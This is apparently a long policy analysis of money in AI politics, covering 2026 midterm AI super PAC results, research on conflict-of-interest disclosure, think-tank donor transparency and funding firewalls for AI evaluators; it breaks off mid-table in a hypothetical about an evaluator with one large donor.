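Public First called election night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' success at least partly to worry about AI and technology. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

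Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, and this is the more convincing reading. People in exit polls can call any number of issues a major factor, and the question combined AI with data centres. A voter worried that a data centre will raise her electricity bill may have no opinion about safety tests for advanced models. Democrats also gained more than 40 House seats, many in places where AI money played no part.

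### Why wins do not show that the money worked

Candidates' party affiliation explains the results much better than funding does. The table lists the main candidates that the two networks backed in general elections, leaving out most safe seats.

| | Backed by Leading the Future | Backed by Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Moskowitz won | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won |
| Republicans | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost | Ricketts won; De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost |

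Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of these 13 people, compared with 8 for predicting that all of Public First's candidates would win and all of Leading the Future's would lose. In Florida, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, the industry-backed Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat the Republican backed by the safety side.

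The safety side looked strong partly because it had mostly attacked the party that was about to lose. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million against Republicans and less than $1 million against Democrats. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.

The 11 out of 11 record is less impressive than it looks. Both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so they had ten separate targets, nine of them Republicans. If each of those nine already had a 90% chance of losing, all nine would lose 39% of the time without the groups' involvement. If the chance was 80%, all nine would lose 13% of the time, and more often in practice, because a national swing moves every race in the same direction. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez,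 a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, but he is one case, and an incumbent can lose for many reasons.

Win rates are also easy to inflate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, boasted of winning about 92% of its races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), she calls Fairshake's approach a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards allies and easily improves the record. Leading the Future did much the same in the autumn, when it spent mostly on safe seats.

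A super PAC's effect on elections depends on how much its money changes each candidate's chances. If it supports ten candidates who each have a 60% chance of winning, and its advertisements raise that to 63%, about six of them will win on average. That is 0.3 more than would have won without the advertisements.

Research on House elections suggests effects of roughly this size are realistic. The economist Steven Levitt studied pairs of candidates who faced each other more than once between 1972 and 1990, which removes most differences in their appeal. He found that an extra $100,000 (about $250,000 today) gained a candidate at most a third of a percentage point. If outside money works equally well, Leading the Future's $259,574 gained Moskowitz about a third of a point and Public First's $857,426 gained his opponent just over one, in a race Moskowitz won by five.

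Most of the AI money went to primaries, including more than $20 million on Bores alone. Primary voters can't choose by party and may know little about the candidates, so the spending may have had larger effects there than in general elections. But one race in which both sides spent heavily isn't enough to measure those effects.

A super PAC could learn much more about the effect of its ads by picking 20 similar districts and advertising in only ten of them, chosen at random. But few donors would agree to stay out of ten winnable races to get a clean comparison.

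Legislators don't have that comparison either. They see that someone attacked a colleague and the colleague lost. According to White, fear of Fairshake gave the cryptocurrency industry much of its power in Congress. Hashim expects members to fear Leading the Future less after November. If members now fear Guardrails Alliance instead, its $11.7 million could affect the next AI bill even if it changed no votes in Ohio.

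## What disclosure achieves

When a think tank publishes its donors' names, a legislator can discount what its experts tell her. Having to publish the names may stop the think tank from taking money it would be embarrassed to explain. Researchers can also combine many groups' lists to find out, for instance, that five witnesses at one hearing share a funder. Disclosure rules rely mostly on legislators discounting what they hear, which is the effect with the weakest evidence.

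### Advice about a jar of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether a warning about an adviser's conflict of interest helps the person who gets the advice. In the experiment, 147 undergraduates played either adviser or estimator. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

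An estimator earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. Some advisers earned money on the same terms. The others earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50. For half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator was shown a note in large type about how the adviser made money.

| Average per round (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
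|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised advisers' average suggestion by $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but the gap between the suggestions and their estimates grew by only about $2.50. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the scepticism they expected, or because they felt free to mislead someone who had been warned.

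The typical error was larger with disclosure than without it because individual estimates were so scattered, even though their average, $18.14, was almost exactly right. Most people undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved an estimate closer to the true value. The fall in estimators' pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, addresses some of these problems. In a second experiment it describes, 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when the conflict was undisclosed and $255,394 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. Cain reports similar effects on pay.

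An AI safety advocate usually believes what she says, unlike an adviser who knowingly inflates a price, so disclosure may be even less useful to her audience. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A legislator who learns that a foundation funds a sincere expert still doesn't know how much to discount the expert's advice.

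### Less trust, more compliance

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews experiments in which advisers earned a reward if someone chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers kept quiet about the reward, 52% of people followed their advice. When advisers disclosed it, people trusted the advice less, but 81% followed it because they didn't want to deny the adviser the reward.

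In a follow-up, 84% of people followed the advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when a third party disclosed it. Letting people reconsider after the adviser had left also reduced compliance. A congressional committee could likewise have its own staff circulate details of witnesses' funding before a hearing. A senator probably won't worry about hurting a witness's feelings, but an aide who has worked with the witness for years might.

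A disclosed tie can even sound like a qualification. In one of Sah's experiments, about 450 men watched an actor play a surgeon who described two treatments for prostate cancer. When he added that surgeons are biased towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he didn't. The men took the admission as a sign of expertise. A legislator could take "Our lab works closely with Anthropic" the same way.

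The best-designed disclosure that Sah describes had little effect. The Cleveland Clinic wrote to patients before their appointments if their doctor had financial ties to industry of $20,000 or more. In a trial with just over 1,900 patients, 57% of those who got this letter knew about the tie afterwards, but the group trusted their doctors as much as patients who got an ordinary letter did. A committee may respond differently, because it can call another witness more easily than a patient can switch doctors.

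### Conflicts that people can refuse

Advisers in the coin experiment could not avoid the conflict of interest, but a think tank can turn down a grant. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested how much this difference matters by having people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid of 900. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure again made their advice less accurate. Their advice was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure and 29 without it.

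The researchers then let advisers choose between a conflicted reward and one that depended on accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% took the conflicted reward, but only 33% did when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the share of listeners who came within ten dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the conflicted reward gave ethical reasons, and they earned less than those who accepted it.

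A third experiment found that voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure, but the researchers told listeners whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Real readers rarely notice that a donor page is missing. Turning down money is also much harder for a group with only one willing funder than for a participant giving up a few dollars in a laboratory.

Disclosure may also remind advisers of what their profession expects. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where the norm was to put clients first and increased it where the norm was self-interest. *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (On Think Tanks, 2025) points out that think tanks have no common code of ethics like the one many journalists use. The effect of disclosure on think tanks is therefore hard to predict.

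### Ten years of Open Payments

The largest real-world test of disclosure is Open Payments, a US government website that since 2014 has listed what drug and device companies give individual doctors. The companies file the reports, and doctors have 45 days to dispute them. For 2025, the site has 17.07 million records of payments totaling $14.67 billion, according to the *Open Payments* page of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

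The national disclosure law seems to have reduced some gifts to doctors. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with neighbouring states that did not. After the national law, the number of doctors getting meals from four large drug companies fell by nearly 900 a year in the average neighbouring state, relative to the state with the older law. Travel payments did not change significantly in the main analysis.

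Other studies found weaker effects. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, followed 50,000 doctors and 16 diabetes drugs and found no significant average change in payments after the data went online. Payments to the heaviest prescribers may have risen. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that surgeons received more payments, but the median payment was smaller. Non-research payments rose from $3.33 billion in 2024 (CMS) to $3.92 billion in 2025 (PALTmed, *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data*). Disclosure has not ended these payments, though they might have risen faster without it.

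Evidence on prescribing is mixed too. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) found that doctors near the Massachusetts border prescribed less in all three drug classes studied after the state's 2009 disclosure law. But Massachusetts restricted gifts and meals at the same time, so disclosure may explain only part of the drop. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when Open Payments began covering nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2021, the generic share of their prescriptions rose by an extra 0.23 percentage points, or 23 prescriptions in 10,000.

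Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, note that fewer than 5% of American adults had visited the disclosure website or knew of their doctor's payments. Yet after nationwide disclosure began, patients' trust in their own doctors fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, relative to states that already had disclosure laws. It fell whether or not patients knew of any payment. The comparison group had only 144 people in three states. If the result holds, news about payments in general made people suspicious of doctors who had taken nothing. Disclosure could also reduce trust in AI researchers who have no conflicts of interest.

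The small readership matters less for investigation, because one reporter or economist can inform millions of people who never look at the data. Cheng and colleagues could count the meals only because companies had to report them, and *Hall of Mirrors* depended on the tax returns of corporate foundations. Making such investigation possible is the best-supported benefit of disclosure, but it requires machine-readable names, dates and amounts, which a page of donors' logos doesn't provide.

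### Stars for think tanks

Transparify, an initiative based in Georgia, began rating think tanks' openness about their funding in 2013. A group gets five stars if it publishes who gave, how much and for what, and none if it keeps every donor secret. A separate label, "deceptive", covers groups that seem open but hide major donors, according to a post on the LSE's blog (2017). The Open Society Foundations, which paid for Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks* (2014), had an interest in the ratings because they also finance think tanks.

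Think tanks' scores rose in Transparify's transparency ratings. CMI's *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations* reports that Transparify wrote to the directors of 169 think tanks in 47 countries months before rating them. By 2016, dozens had become more open and only two had become less open. By December 2018, 95 think tanks had four or five stars, according to Transparify (2018), though some of these had joined the ratings later.

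The star ratings alone probably did little. Transparify had expected a bad score and the promise of another rating a year later to be enough, but very few think tanks changed without direct contact or national press coverage. It had also hoped that funders would require openness from their grantees, but only two small funders had begun to encourage it. There was no comparison group, so some think tanks might have become more open anyway.

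Many American think tanks still don't disclose their donors. Sludge's *This Testimony Is Sponsored by Lockheed Martin* (2025) reports that when the Quincy Institute launched a funding tracker for 50 leading think tanks, 18 of them (36%) disclosed nothing about their donors. The tracker now covers 75, and about 40% name no donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*. The share may have risen because the added groups are more secretive, not because disclosure got worse. If the original 18 still name no donors, then about 12 of the 25 added groups don't either.

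Quincy, which opposed the Iran war, suggests that defence money may explain why so many think tanks supported it. But Quincy says some of those supporters, including the American Enterprise Institute, reveal nothing about their donors, so the tracker can't show who was funding them. The tracker covers money from governments and Pentagon contractors, but not from AI companies or safety foundations.

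### Witness forms and the EU register

The US House of Representatives requires non-government witnesses to disclose any federal grants and contracts, and any money from foreign governments, from the previous 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also say whether they are directors or advisers of an organisation with an interest in the subject. They do not have to disclose private donors, so a RAND witness would list relevant federal contracts but could omit RAND's grants from Coefficient Giving, and a witness from a group that OpenAI funds could omit OpenAI. The Senate has no uniform rule like this.

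The EU Transparency Register requires more disclosure. Lobbyists generally have to sign up before they can meet senior officials, and under a 2021 agreement non-commercial groups must publish their budget and name any donor that gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget. A company could therefore give €500,000 to a think tank with a €5 million budget without being named. A dominant foundation would be named, but if it gave through an intermediary, the register might show only the intermediary.

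### What AI groups publish

The table asks the same questions about five groups that work on AI policy or spend money on it.

| Public record, early December 2026 | Donors named? | Amounts? | Conditions or limits on money | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (tests AI models) | Yes | No | Refuses money from AI companies and frontier developers' staff | Free model credits; staff's social ties |
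| Future of Life Institute (wants strict rules) | Main donor is Lightcone, whose own donors are unclear | Yes, for Lightcone | Says Tallinn is the only donor who influences its positions | Tallinn, a board member, was an early Anthropic investor |
| Public First Action (pro-safety) | Anthropic; need not name others | $40M from Anthropic | Anthropic's gift is not for elections | Anthropic |
| Leading the Future's super PACs (want light regulation) | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | Election reports need not say | Donors include OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz's founders |
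| American Enterprise Institute (free-market think tank) | No | No | None published for donors | None published for donors |

Five groups are too few to represent the field, but among them, the gaps in disclosure depend on a group's legal form and what it chooses to publish, not on its side of the debate. METR could improve its entry in an afternoon by adding funding amounts.

Even a complete donor list can come out too late to inform debate on a bill. Suppose someone gave to a charity in January 2025 to support its work on New York's RAISE Act. The governor signed the bill that December. The charity's 2025 tax return was due in May 2026, or in November with the usual extension. The public copy need not name the donor, whether the gift came directly or through a donor-advised fund.

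Shareholdings are the other big omission. Open Payments covers the stakes that doctors and their close relatives hold in reporting companies, which were worth $1.25 billion in 2025. No comparable program requires a think tank to disclose that its main donor owns part of an AI company, and neither does a five-star rating.

### The case for privacy

Donor lists can also help people punish donors. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members, who had good reason to fear losing their jobs or being attacked. The Supreme Court sided with the NAACP in 1958. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state their major donors' names in confidence. The state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of those filings online.

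AI safety groups have reason to worry as well. OpenAI's subpoenas showed that a question about funding can become a demand for private messages, and White House allies have used donors' ties to attack safety groups. Companies are less exposed because they pay their lobbyists out of revenue and have no donors to disclose.

Disclosure can also make listeners ignore good advice. Sah and Feiler (2020) call this the "disclosure penalty" in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*. Transparify's supporters reply that hardly any think tank became more secretive after disclosing its funding, which suggests that disclosure did little harm. But the groups with the most to fear from disclosure may never have disclosed their funding.

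A narrower rule could meet most of these objections. A group would name anyone who supplies at least 5% of its annual income, and any AI company, or major investor in one, that gives more than $5,000. Other donors would stay private. If a gift came through an intermediary, the group would name the original donor. A large donor facing a credible threat could stay anonymous if an outside auditor confirmed that the donor had no financial interest in AI, and if such gifts made up no more than 15% of the group's income. The rule would cover money and shares but not messages or membership lists.

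Under this rule, the names of the NAACP's ordinary members would have stayed private, while the public would have known about the Garland Fund's $100,000. The rule would not shield Moskovitz from political attacks. That is a real drawback, but someone who pays for much of a policy debate has a weaker claim to privacy than someone who sends $50.

A law requiring all of these disclosures could face a constitutional challenge after the 2021 ruling. Funders could achieve much of this disclosure by making it a condition of their grants. Coefficient Giving could change what many safety groups disclose by adding one clause to its contracts. Congressional committees could get disclosures from groups on every side by adding a question about private funders to the witness form.

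### A model statement

An imagined think tank, the Harbour Institute, could publish the following.

> **Who pays for the Harbour Institute** (1 December 2026). The institute received $4 million this year. The Alder Foundation gave $2.4 million (60%) in general support, to spend by the end of 2027. About a quarter of the foundation's assets are Anthropic shares. Both the foundation and the institute supported compulsory incident reporting before the grant. The Birch Fund gave $800,000 (20%) for a study of incident reporting, with money from Ana Ruiz, a former Google engineer who still owns Google shares. The fund's comments on a draft are on the study's web page. One person gave $400,000 (10%) through a donor-advised fund and has asked for privacy because of threats. The institute's auditor knows the donor's name and has confirmed that the donor has no job or investments in AI. About 1,900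 people gave the remaining $400,000 (10%), none more than $5,000. OpenAI also provided model credits worth $30,000. The director's husband works at Google DeepMind, and two of the 14 staff own more than $10,000 of Nvidia shares. The institute updates this page within 30 days of any gift that changes it. A spreadsheet of gifts since 2020 is available to download.

Few people at a hearing would read a long disclosure, so the committee's staff could put two sentences under the director's name: "The Alder Foundation, which owns Anthropic shares, provides 60% of the Harbour Institute's income. The foundation supports this bill."

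## Firewalls and other ways to protect independence

Publishing a donor's name does not reduce the donor's power over a grantee. A firewall is a rule or structure that keeps a funder from affecting the content of the work it pays for. Funders can affect research by choosing the question, changing or suppressing the results, or ending the funding. Most protections address only one or two of these.

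| Arrangement | Choice of question | Control of results | Power to end support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Sponsors advise, scientists decide | Blocked | Delayed by five-year funding |
| Trial registration | Unchanged | Partly blocked | Unchanged |
| Right to publish | Unchanged | Mostly blocked | Unchanged |
| Newsroom firewall | Funder picks the subject, editors pick the stories | Blocked | Unchanged |
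| Cap on each donor's share | Unchanged | Unchanged | Less damaging |
| Pooled fund | Shared, unless one donor dominates | Depends on the contract | Shared, unless one donor dominates |
| Long general-support grant | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | Delayed |
| Endowment | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980 to study how emissions affect health, a subject on which their interests often conflict. According to HEI's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), government and industry provide balanced shares of its funding. They approve HEI's directors, who can't be affiliated with any sponsor, and the directors appoint the scientists who choose and judge the research.

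Those scientists sit on two committees. As *HEI's Research and Review Processes* explains, the Research Committee calls for proposals, picks studies and oversees them until the investigators hand in their final report. A Review Committee that had no part in choosing the study then writes a critique, and HEI publishes the two together, whatever the result. The committees are separate because people who picked a study have a reason to defend it. HEI also takes no positions on policy.

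Sponsors help set the priorities for each five-year plan and may comment on a draft call for proposals. Under HEI's *Conflict of Interest Policies*, they can't apply for the money or help decide who gets it, and their employees can't sit on either committee. The rules leave some gaps, because HEI may use sponsors' employees on visits to laboratories and, if they have unique expertise, as outside reviewers of special reports.

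All this is expensive. In the year to June 2025, HEI's main programme spent $4.8 million on studies and $1.5 million on selecting, managing and reviewing them, or about 32 cents for every dollar of research, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has published findings that carmakers can't have welcomed. One study of 68.5 million older Americans found a higher risk of death from fine particles even below the legal limit, according to RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects*. Another found that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced harm to newborns. After researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems in 2002 with a statistical model that most studies of one common type relied on, HEI published revised results for a large study it had funded. These examples show that HEI can publish unwelcome results, but testing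 whether it is unbiased would require comparing its findings with those of similar studies that carmakers or the EPA alone had funded.

### The Six Cities study

HEI is best known for checking someone else's research. In 1993 Harvard researchers who had followed people in six cities for 14 to 16 years reported that those in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, were 26% more likely to die prematurely than those in Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest. In 1997 the EPA used this study, among many others, to set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. An industry-backed group then sent protesters in white lab coats to Capitol Hill to accuse Harvard of hiding "secret" data.

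The Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012) gives the university's side of what followed. As a compromise, the researchers gave a warehouse full of data to HEI, which spent three years reanalyzing it. The reanalysis team checked samples of about 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates against the researchers' files and found very few discrepancies, but it found a programming error that had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time. Correcting the error added 14 deaths to the analysis and barely changed the conclusions. HEI confirmed the original findings in 2000.

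The arrangement worked because HEI could examine data that Harvard would not give to its critics, and the critics had less reason to distrust a body that carmakers helped fund. An evaluator of AI models could likewise examine evidence that a company has good reason to keep from the public.

But a firewall can't make an agency use the finding it protects, and the reanalysis did not settle the policy. President Clinton approved the limits in 1997, three years before HEI reported. Two decades later, the EPA's head, Scott Pruitt, was raising the "secret science" complaint again, according to Harvard Magazine (2018). The agency then decided to stop calculating the economic value of health gains when it sets pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*).

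HEI's balanced funding is also not secure. In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for its air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If all the industry money went to that programme, the EPA's share of the joint funding fell from 45% to 30%. HigherGov, which compiles federal grant data, lists a new EPA award of $15 million over the five years from September 2025. The 2011 award was $25 million, according to EPOnline's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011). The EPA still supports HEI, and also paid it $5.1 million for energy research in the latest year, but neither government nor industry has to keep matching the other's contributions.

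### Registering heart trials

Trial registration addresses a narrower problem. Before they know the results, researchers publicly record which outcome will decide whether a treatment worked, so anyone can see if they or their sponsor later switch to a more favorable one.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later had been registered before publication, compared with none of the 30 earlier trials.

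| Result on the main outcome | Before 2000 | 2000 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that as the main result, nearly half of the trials could have looked like successes, close to the earlier 57%. Industry had given money or drugs to 23 of the 25, so registered trials seem able to produce results that disappoint a sponsor.

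A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become much more involved in designing trials. If those changes alone would have cut the success rate from 57% to 30%, registration would account for only 22 points of the 49-point drop. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their design can't show what caused the drop.

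Their list of trials raises two further doubts. The registry opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before then, so they must have registered partway through. Also, by a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only four of the later ones measured something like blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to improve than survival. But this change in outcomes can't explain much of the fall, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

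An AI evaluator could register the tasks it will set a model, how much help the model will get, and what score would count as dangerous. A think tank could register the wording of a poll. Registration wouldn't help much with an essay arguing for a bill, because the essay has no main outcome to record. Registration also leaves the funder free to choose the question.

### The right to publish

A contract can guarantee researchers the right to publish whatever they find. HEI goes further by publishing every result itself, so findings come out even if the researchers would rather not publish them.

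A right to publish does little to protect independence if the sponsor helped write the paper. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which examines tobacco-funded research on second-hand smoke, recommends that journals disclose a sponsor's funding and its role in conducting the research and preparing the paper. Its evidence on how companies shape such research came from millions of pages of internal tobacco industry documents, and most other industries have never had to release similar records.

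The terms of METR's October 2026 review let Anthropic veto or redact any of it, so METR had no guaranteed right to publish. A better contract would give the company 30 days to remove details that could help an attacker, and would let the evaluator state how much the company removed and whether the cuts affected the conclusions.

### The Tarbell Center's fellows

Foundations have given $11 billion to non-profit journalism worldwide since 2009, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Newsrooms that take this money usually promise that donors will have no say over stories. The magazine Filter is more candid than most in its *Editorial Independence Policy*. It admits that a restricted grant can affect which areas it covers, though not the views it expresses, and it labels the articles that such grants pay for.

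The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. Coefficient Giving is its largest donor, and the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell says it never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles" and that the reporters answer to editors at their host newsrooms.

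*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC News in late 2025 about an article on OpenAI's legal demands to non-profit critics. A Tarbell fellow had written the article, and the critics included the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. NBC added a disclosure after the complaint. OpenAI's complaint about the missing disclosure was fair, but the company doesn't seem to have disputed the reporting. Semafor, which published Tani's article, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow itself and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

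The Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It didn't compare them with articles by other reporters on the same beat, who also write a lot about regulation. Its list of suspicious topics includes deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres, which are mostly the present harms that other critics accuse safety donors of neglecting. Crozier (2026) renewed the newspaper's attack in September in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, this time stressing links to Anthropic.

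The Examiner makes a better point about the amount of coverage. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs, and Tarbell's programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Even if editors choose every story, donors have paid for more reporting on AI than there would otherwise have been, and a firewall around the content doesn't change that. A fellow who hopes for another Tarbell job could also still avoid stories about Tarbell's donors. Researchers could check this by comparing how often fellows and staff reporters at the same outlets write critically about AI safety funders.

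There is some evidence of independence. Tani notes that fellows have written stories critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Tarbell also publishes the newsletter Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*. Transformer revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the company's first gift to influence federal elections. This was unwelcome news for the candidates that safety donors favoured.

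Tani also asked a leading expert on media ethics about the fellowships. The expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### Recusal and divestment

Recusal changes who uses the funder's powers without reducing those powers. At HEI, a reviewer with a conflict of interest leaves the room while the others discuss the application, and doesn't score it or vote. If too many reviewers have to leave, HEI brings in outside experts.

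Coefficient Giving's best-known conflict of interest, over its 2017 grant to OpenAI, shows how disclosure differs from recusal. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, published Karnofsky's personal ties to people at OpenAI, but he still took a seat on OpenAI's board. A stricter rule would bar anyone with a large shareholding in an AI company, or a partner or housemate who works there, from deciding grants to groups that evaluate that company or its rivals. Because so few people make AI safety grants, the rule could exclude some of the best informed, and Coefficient would need to bring in outsiders, as HEI does. Coefficient also says it has no involvement in coverage decisions at the newsrooms where Tarbell's fellows work. That protects the stories, but it doesn't cover who decides whether to renew Tarbell's grant.

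Recusal is weakest when the conflict belongs to the donor, because the staff who still make the decision know whose money they are giving away. Divestment would remove the conflict created by the donor's shares, but not by friendships or old loyalties. If the estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake are right, selling it in early 2025 would also have given up more than $11 billion that could now go to charity. There is little direct evidence on whether recusal or divestment changes which grants a foundation makes.

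### Caps, pools and long grants

A group can limit the share of its income that comes from any one donor. METR once applied such a limit to gifts from AI companies' employees. A limit makes losing a donor less damaging, but it probably does little for the group's reputation if people react to partial sponsorship as they did to Kellogg's. It also fails if one donor's money arrives by several routes.

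Pooled funds can hide how much an organization depends on one donor. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million, with $4 million coming directly from one donor and $3 million from a pooled fund. The donor appears to provide 40% of the budget. But if the same donor supplies 80% of the pool, its real share is ($4 million + 0.8 × $3 million) / $10 million, or 64%. A cap on each donor's share therefore has to trace pooled money back to the original donors. The people who run the pool also need the power to refuse their largest contributor, who could otherwise threaten to leave.

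A funding pool with many equal donors can still be biased if they all want the same thing, as the industry-backed International Life Sciences Institute appears to have been. The Health Effects Institute's pool is more credible because its sponsors disagree with each other.

*How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* proposes independent research funds that companies would have to pay into, and *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recommends independent administration of industry money. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's current revenue would raise about $67 million a year. Companies couldn't withdraw from a levy, but they could lobby to cut it or to influence who runs the fund.

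Long general-support grants give a donor less say over which questions a group studies and delay the point at which the donor can withdraw. There is little evidence that they make groups bolder. *Hall of Mirrors* found that nonprofits comment more just after a grant, but its method can't show whether a group with steady funding is more independent. The pressure to please the donor also returns as renewal approaches. An endowment removes that pressure, but it also means nobody can cut off a group that does bad work.

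Public money replaces dependence on a donor with dependence on politicians. According to FedScoop's *DOGE went 'slash and burn' on EPA grants. Scientists fear 'grave' impacts*, the EPA cancelled research grants, including some for clean air and water projects. It planned to cancel another 781 grants, most of them for environmental justice, according to Eos' *EPA to Cancel Nearly 800 Environmental Justice Grants*. A government that wants its country's AI companies to win has an interest in what evaluators report, just as a donor does.

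### Anthropic's fund and METR's refusal

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund can't be used for political purposes, and Olson reports that this ban applies abroad as well as in the United States. The ban isn't a firewall, because Anthropic could still choose a think tank's research question and decide whether to renew the grant. To have a firewall, the fund would need directors from outside the company and separate scientific review, as at HEI.

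The ban also doesn't cover AnthroPAC, a political action committee that Anthropic formed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each per year, and it can give directly to candidates.

METR's refusal of money from AI companies goes further than a firewall, because companies can't threaten to withdraw money they don't give. But it also means METR has to rely more on foundations, some of which have their own ties to AI companies. HEI took half its money from the industry it studied and still published results that the industry disliked. An AI evaluator funded equally by companies and government might be as credible as one that refuses company money, if it had committees like HEI's.

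HEI's researchers can measure the air beside a road without Ford's permission, but METR can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. A developer that dislikes a report could delay access to its next model, however the evaluator is funded. To prevent that, the evaluator would need a contract guaranteeing access to the next few models regardless of what it reports, or a law requiring developers to provide access.

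### An evaluator with one large donor

A hypothetical evaluator has a budget of $10 million a year. One foundation gives $7 million, and several smaller donors give the rest. The foundation has never interfered, but the director knows she would have to lay off most of her staff if the foundation stopped giving.

| Rule | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to publish, with registered tests | Foundation can't suppress or reshape results | Perhaps two staff, $400,000 a year |
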